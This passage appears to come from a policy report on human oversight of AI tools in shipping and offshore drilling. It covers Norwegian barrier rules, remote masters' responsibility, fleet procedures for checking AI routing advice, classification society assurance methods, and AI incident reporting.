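In its memorandum of May 2025, Havtil applies its existing risk and barrier requirements to AI, so companies on the Norwegian shelf do not need to wait for a special law or decide whether their software counts as high-risk under the EU's definition.

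Norway's Management Regulations require companies to have barriers that can detect conditions that may lead to an accident, make an accident less likely, and limit the harm if one happens. Where a company needs more than one barrier, the barriers must be sufficiently independent of each other. Workers must know what each barrier is for and which ones are out of action.

A driller who sees only values that the AI software has already processed would therefore not count as an independent barrier against its bad advice. The company could add a separate measurement or an automatic limit on pump rate that does not use the AI. The driller would need to know if that limit was switched off for maintenance.

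This approach has clear advantages. It already applies, and it covers simple rule-based controllers as well as neural networks, since either can cause an accident. It also focuses on the whole operation, whereas Article 14 mainly concerns the design of the AI system. But the rules are general, so companies have to judge what is sufficient, and Havtil's follow-up found that many in the industry took it for granted that a person would step in. The memorandum will change little unless inspectors ask for evidence that a person can intervene.

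The Norwegian rules also place the main duty on the company that operates the installation. Shipping companies have duties too, but the law gives one person, the master, overall responsibility for the ship.

### Whether a person can be responsible without control

When a rule names a responsible person, that person may be blamed for an accident they had no real chance to prevent. Da Luz calls this a "capability gap", in which a person is responsible but lacks the information, time, authority or means to act on that responsibility. Being told they were responsible would not have helped the operator in the example of a vessel driving towards a platform, who had about six seconds after the alarm, or *Sjoborg*'s captain, who reached the bridge after the thrusters had already lost most of their power.

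Da Luz distinguishes a master's operational responsibility, the duty to run the ship safely, from liability for harm. The MASS Code deals with the first and leaves the second to other law, so a court may find that a master had command but was not at fault. That is little comfort to a master who waits years for the verdict, and a company or prosecutor may start with the master simply because the master's name is on the documents.

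The arrangement can also make operations less safe. If a company expects the master to take the blame, it has less reason to spend money on a clearer display or a second operator.

The best reply is that without a named person, it may be unclear who is responsible. A remotely operated ship depends on its owner, the software developer, the remote centre, the communications supplier and the flag state. If the connection gets worse, the centre may wait for the supplier to repair it while the supplier assumes the ship will stop by itself. Someone has to be able to stop the ship without first settling whose fault the problem is. A master who must answer for the voyage also has a strong reason to ask awkward questions before departure, and can refuse to sail.

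The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to make masters help people in danger, where they can do so without serious danger to their own ship. A named master ashore is responsible for this duty but cannot physically pull anyone from the water. Da Luz points out that a master ashore can fulfil the duty only if the ship has suitable equipment and procedures. The MASS Code therefore calls for rescue equipment that people can use safely without a crew on board.

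This reply is convincing except where nobody could make the decision in time. In those cases, naming a person adds nothing to safety, and responsibility should rest with those who designed and approved the arrangement. Kasimatis acknowledges that the practical division of responsibility between the ship, the master and the remote centre is still unsettled.

A named person's responsibility would be fair and useful only if several conditions were met. That person needs at least one source of information that does not depend on the system's own output. The company should test whether ordinary operators who don't know what will fail have enough time to respond, counting the time they need to understand the problem as well as the time to press the button. The person must be able to slow or stop the operation without asking permission or being punished for a false alarm. No one should supervise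 more ships or systems than the tests have shown one person can manage. Records should show what the system recommended and what the person could see, because without them the person may be unable to prove that they had no chance to act.

The company and the supplier would also have to remain responsible for what the person cannot control. If tests showed that operators need three minutes' warning of a collision and a remote master gets 40 seconds, the company should answer for putting the ship into service, and the flag state for approving it.

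## How companies can keep decisions checked and consistent

A company that has to answer for what the person in charge cannot control needs to know how its crews use AI advice and what they do when the advice looks wrong. Without an agreed procedure, one master may follow a recommendation that another would reject in the same weather, and the company may never hear about either decision.

### Why the same situation gets different answers

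A language model usually picks each word at random from the likely continuations, so a planner who asks the same question twice may get two different plans. If a model includes a certain precaution in 80 percent of its drafts, two drafts will differ on it 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so asking again can expose an unstable answer. Agreement proves less, because both drafts will omit the precaution 4 percent of the time, and if the model never includes it, the drafts will always match on this point.

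Routing software that performs a fixed calculation normally gives the same output for the same input. If the recommended route changes between morning and afternoon, the likely cause is a new forecast, a new sensor reading or a software update. A new forecast is a good reason to change a route, but an unannounced update is more of a problem because what officers learned about the old version may no longer apply.

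Two systems may disagree because they use different data or models, as NORCE's Rodica Mihai pointed out about drilling software. They may also be designed for different goals. For example, one routing tool may minimise fuel use while another minimises the ship's motion. Mihai told Havtil that drilling will increasingly combine systems from several suppliers, which can make errors harder to detect. But when the crew can see that two systems disagree, they have a reason to check.

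Two crews may treat the same advice differently because they differ in experience, tiredness or pressure from the office. The same display could also lead them to opposite mistakes. The Indian classification society IRClass (2026) warns that officers who see only a numerical risk score, without the data and reasons behind it, often either rely on it too much or dismiss the system altogether.

Some of this variation is sound judgement. A master with a heavy deck cargo or a sick engineer may be right to refuse a route that another master accepts. To find out whether masters would still disagree in the same conditions, a company can send the same recorded case to several of them. If seven out of 12 accept the recommendation and five reject it, two masters picked at random would disagree about 53 percent of the time. The ship and weather are identical, so the difference comes from the masters.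 The company still has to ask for their reasons, because the five may have noticed something that the seven missed.

### How consistency can spread one mistake

The easiest way to make crews consistent is to tell them all to follow the software. Suppose a company has 50 ships, and each master, deciding independently, makes a wrong decision 2 percent of the time. On average, one master is wrong on any given occasion, and the decisions of the other 49 show what that master should have done.

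Now suppose that all 50 follow the same tool, which is wrong for every ship at once 2 percent of the time. The expected number of wrong decisions is the same, but they all happen together, on average on one occasion in 50. Comparing the ships won't reveal the mistake to a manager, because they will all agree.

One software update may correct a shared mistake everywhere, but someone has to find it first. To do that, the company needs some decisions made independently of the tool. For a sample of voyages, it could ask officers to write their own plan before they see the software's.

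In *The Human Perspective on the Future of Maritime Safety*, Saito (2026) describes a balance between procedures, which provide consistency, and human judgement, which provides adaptability. Saito, who manages ship management certification at the Japanese classification society ClassNK, adds that a ship can meet every formal requirement and still perform poorly. He wants auditors to ask whether a safety management system exists and whether it produces the intended results.

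### What each procedure would catch

The safety management system is the natural place for rules about AI, because crews already have to follow it and auditors already inspect it. *Maritime AI* (Waters and Ryan, 2025), a law firm's checklist, recommends updating the system's manuals, training and familiarisation to cover AI. *Who's At The Helm?* (Ramsden, 2026), also written by a lawyer, adds that companies should define permissible uses and decide who can disable a misbehaving system. *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), from the French classification society Bureau Veritas, gives more technical recommendations. The table combines the main proposals from these three sources with a rule for disagreements.

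| Procedure | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted uses | An engineer who asks a public chatbot for operating steps | Wrong advice from a permitted tool |
| Named decision-maker | Two people who each assume that the other has approved a plan | Approval without checking |
| Check from an independent source | An old forecast or a faulty sensor | An error that both sources share |
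| Rule for disagreements | A choice of whichever answer is cheaper | A mistake on which everyone agrees |
| Log of advice and overrides | A ship that accepts or rejects everything | Bad advice that nobody reviews |
| Monitoring of accuracy | A decline after an update or a change of route | A rare error that has not happened yet |
| Authority to stop | Continued use of a tool that someone knows is faulty | A fault that nobody has noticed |

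A list of permitted uses matters most for tools the company never bought. Grant, in *Offshore energy industry urged to prioritise safety in the era of AI*, quotes DNV's Graham Faiz on an engineer who uses generative AI to write operating procedures for new equipment. A purchasing department would not notice this. Waters and Ryan suggest banning public generative AI for guidance on safety-critical tasks, and telling crews to treat such tools as "a cadet and not a captain".

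Vikas Trivedi of the ship manager Synergy Marine Group suggests a stricter limit in Splash247's *The boundless promise and fragile foundations of AI at sea*, saying that companies should not use AI they cannot audit, explain and control. Taken literally, this rule would exclude many neural networks, so a company that adopts it has to decide how much explanation is enough.

A low override rate does not show whether crews are checking the AI's advice, so someone has to review a sample of the advice they accepted as well as the overrides. Waters and Ryan understandably also value records as evidence that an owner took proper care, but officers who expect a court to read the log may leave out doubts that would help a colleague.

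An AI tool's accuracy is hard to monitor using data from one ship. Suppose reviewers check 20 recommendations per ship each month, and the tool's error rate rises from 5 to 15 percent. The expected number of errors on one ship rises from one to three, but three or more would occur by chance in about one month in 13 even if the error rate stayed at 5 percent. Across 50 ships, the expected total rises from 50 to 150, far more than chance would explain. The office therefore has to monitor accuracy across the fleet, but it should also check each type of ship separately, since a fleet average can hide a problem limited to one type.

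People both on board and ashore need the authority to stop an AI system. Bureau Veritas recommends that operators be able to halt, shut down or override a system at any time. This protects one ship, but only someone ashore can withdraw a faulty tool from the whole fleet, and the fault may appear outside office hours. Waters and Ryan divide the work of a collision-avoidance trial among several departments. The safety manager updates procedures and collects feedback, the IT department vets the supplier, and operations staff compare performance with earlier results. They don't explicitly make anyone responsible for ending the trial, a gap that Ramsden's advice would fill.

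### A departure in bad weather

In a made-up case, a cargo ship is due to leave at 18:00 as a storm approaches. The company's routing tool recommends a direct route of 600 nautical miles at 15 knots, which crosses the storm's path after 240 miles. The navigating officer has already planned a southern route that is 90 miles and six hours longer.

On the direct route, the ship would reach the storm's path after 16 hours, at 10:00 the next morning. The tool predicts heavy seas there at 16:00, which leaves a margin of six hours. The officer's forecast puts them there at 11:00, which leaves one hour. If the swell slows the ship to 13 knots, the ship will arrive at about 12:30 and meet the worst of the weather.

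The master starts with the list of permitted uses. In an example from Bureau Veritas, an imaginary navigation system may be used only when visibility is above two miles and there is no extreme weather within 200 miles. The example lists operation in a storm as misuse in one place and "moderate storms" as acceptable in another. Two masters could easily read that differently, so the company should set a maximum wave height and state whether its limits apply in port or along the whole route. In this case, the storm is 400 miles from the port but would come within 200 miles of the ship during the voyage. If the limits cover the whole route, the tool's recommendation is not enough to justify the direct route.

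This does not make the officer's plan right. The procedure names the master as the decision-maker, so the routing office can't treat its own plan as approved. The master looks for the cause of the disagreement and finds that the tool used the 06:00 forecast, while the officer used the one from noon. Both forecasts came from the same weather service, so the master gets an independent one from another service, which also expects the storm early.

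The company's rule for disagreements is to choose a plan that stays within the limits under every credible forecast, and to wait if no plan does. The southern route qualifies. The rule would work equally well if the officer had used the old forecast, because it does not assume that either the person or the software is right.

Suppose the extra six hours cost $10,000 and storm damage would cost $500,000. The longer route saves money on average if it lowers the chance of damage by more than two percentage points. Nobody can estimate the chance that precisely an hour before departure, which is a good reason to agree on the rule in advance. Ships following the rule will sometimes take the longer route when the shorter one would have been safe. If managers complain each time, masters will soon find reasons to avoid the rule.

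The log records both plans, the times of the forecasts, the software version and the master's reason. Routing decisions are easier to check than many others because weather records later show roughly what the ship would have met on the route it did not take, so the office can judge the rejected advice as well as the plan the master followed. If the office finds that 11 other ships got the 06:00 forecast that afternoon, the fault is in the data feed. The person with authority to stop the tool can then withdraw its recommendations until the supplier fixes the fault.

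### What classification societies check

Classification societies set technical standards for ships and check that ships meet them, so owners may look to them for proof that an AI product is safe. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 111th session of the International Maritime Organization* (2026) warns that certifiers have no objective standard for AI in navigation equipment, so they must either refuse to approve products or approve them on inconsistent criteria. Two approved products may therefore have passed quite different tests.

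DNV has published the fullest description of a general method. Its *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023) is a recommended practice for building justified confidence in such systems. Hafver (2025) explains in slides for DNV that AI assurance is difficult because the systems are complex, change over time and divide responsibility among several organisations. DNV (2026) recommends modelling the AI together with the people, equipment and surroundings it interacts with, and linking each safety claim to evidence and assumptions. For the routing tool, the claim might be that officers reject unsafe routes. The evidence would be simulator results, and one assumption might be that the forecast is less than six hours old. If a slow data feed makes the forecast older than that, the company has to reconsider the claim. DNV therefore wants assurance to continue for as long as the system is in use.

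*Beyond Technology Readiness* (2026), from the American classification society ABS, addresses the user most directly. It applies a nine-level scale of human readiness to maritime systems, covering the operator's role, the display, alarms, training and procedures, and the organisation around them. At level 4, developers try simple mock-ups with users. At level 7, real users test the full system in an operational environment, and at level 9, the company monitors performance in normal use. A routing tool that has worked reliably for years could still be at level 4 if nobody has studied its users beyond the mock-up stage.

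Owners can ask suppliers for evidence at each level and include the method in their safety management systems. But ABS acknowledges that few rules require this kind of detailed work, and that there is no unified method for measuring human readiness. Two assessors might therefore give the same product different levels.

Lloyd's Register, based in Britain, keeps a register of AI suppliers and products. It sorts the products by certification status, from "Digital Twin Ready" to "Digital Twin Live", and describes their benefits, functions and performance. Many of the listed suppliers offer equipment monitoring. An entry can help a buyer identify a documented product, but none of these categories covers how well crews detect the product's mistakes.

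Lloyd's Register has also tested Orca AI's navigation system on a container ship. MarineLink's *Lloyd's Register Live Trials Orca AI's Navigation Technology Onboard Vessel* (2026) reports that the trial lasted five days in busy Mediterranean waters and focused on how computer vision can support human decisions. This comes closer to assessing the crew and the system together. Five days may be enough to reveal a confusing display, but not to show how officers behave after months of good advice from the system. In the Greek shipping magazine Naftika Chronika, Lloyd's Register also calls for monitoring performance drift and for outputs that people can explain and audit.

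ClassNK has verified that a route-planning program much like the tool in the example is as safe as technology designed under existing regulations, according to Sea and Job's *ClassNK awards first Technology Qualification statement*. MarineLink's *ClassNK Awards Autonomous Notation to Domestic Container Ship* (2026) reports that ClassNK also approved the autonomous navigation system on the *Genbu*, and that ClassNK's guidelines cover concept design through maintenance. These approvals are evidence about the technology, but an owner would still need to know whether officers notice when the route-planning program is working from old data.

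Bureau Veritas's guidance covers more of how people use AI than a product certificate would. It recommends training in the system's limits, a second human check of critical outputs and monitoring of how much operators rely on the system. But it excludes language models and the integration of AI into larger systems, so it doesn't cover plans generated by language models or many disagreements between connected tools. Its labels can also be confusing. In one example, an engineer verifies maintenance recommendations before changing the schedule, but the label for this arrangement means that nobody monitors the system and people intervene only after an incident.

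### How a wider oversight framework compares

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, start with the people who oversee a system. Their framework draws on psychology, law, computer science and other fields, and has at least three layers of oversight. In the routing case, the master works in the real-time layer and can reject a single route. The office works in the systemic layer, where it can see patterns across the fleet and have the tool repaired. An auditor in the compliance layer checks whether the company follows its rules and meets its obligations.

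To monitor a system, people in each layer need to have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the skill and authority to act, and an action that is practical at the time. Describing a failure only as "poor oversight" does not identify which of these was missing or how to fix it. For example, a master who sees only the recommended route lacks information and needs a better display. A master who sees the old forecast time but does not realise that it matters needs training to interpret it.

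DNV and ABS also consider people, technology and organisation as a whole, but they differ from Gaube and colleagues mainly in how they judge success. Classification societies usually ask whether a system meets stated requirements, while Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The second measure is better but much harder to apply, because nobody can easily count prevented accidents.

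Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Using it on the hiring case showed that two official overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. The template can therefore help a company find gaps in its oversight plans. However, none of the four cases was maritime, and they tested whether the template was practical, not whether using it reduced harm.

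The company procedures have even less direct evidence behind them. The lawyers' checklists are advice, as are most of the classification societies' recommendations. Manzey and colleagues' laboratory experiments support independent checks, and Seaspan's coaching of its captains gives weaker support for reviewing logged data. Equinor used its authority to stop when it dropped its control-room assistant, but it did so before the assistant entered service. It is unclear whether a master or manager would as readily stop using a tool that saves fuel every day.

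A company with 50 ships could test some of these procedures itself. It could introduce the disagreement rule on 25 randomly chosen ships and compare how often those ships and the other 25 accepted routes that weather records later showed to be unsafe. Crews might behave differently because they knew about the trial, but the company would learn more than it could from auditing its manuals.

### Why the industry learns little from AI incidents

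In 2025, Havtil said that nobody had developed criteria for reporting AI-related incidents in Norway's petroleum industry. Companies had not reported any such incidents to Havtil, and it had not seen systematic reporting within the companies either. Nobody had investigated an incident involving AI. Havtil may have set criteria since. In shipping, MAIB's accident totals do not show whether AI was involved, although other countries may ask about it on their reporting forms.

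Ordinary accident reports can easily omit AI's role. If the cargo ship had taken the direct route and lost containers, the company might have reported heavy-weather damage without mentioning the routing tool. If the master had rejected the route, rules that cover only accidents would not have required a report, even though one would have been just as useful to other ships with the same software.

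Criteria would need to cover both cases without requiring officers to write a report every time they disagree with the system's advice. A workable rule might be to require a report when advice could have caused serious harm if followed, or when the system failed to warn of a serious danger. The report should include the recommendation, the software version, the data it used, what the person did and how the mistake was discovered. Bureau Veritas already recommends that operators record significant events and report unexpected behaviour to supervisors and maintainers, so much of this information could come from a log the company needs anyway.

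Sharing the reports matters because most companies are too small to see a pattern. A fault that affects each ship once in ten years would appear about once every two years in a fleet of five, but about 100 times a year across 1,000 ships with the same product. Saito suggests standard performance indicators and wider use of anonymised data across the industry. Otherwise, the supplier may be the only one with enough cases to recognise the fault, and it has a commercial reason not to disclose it.
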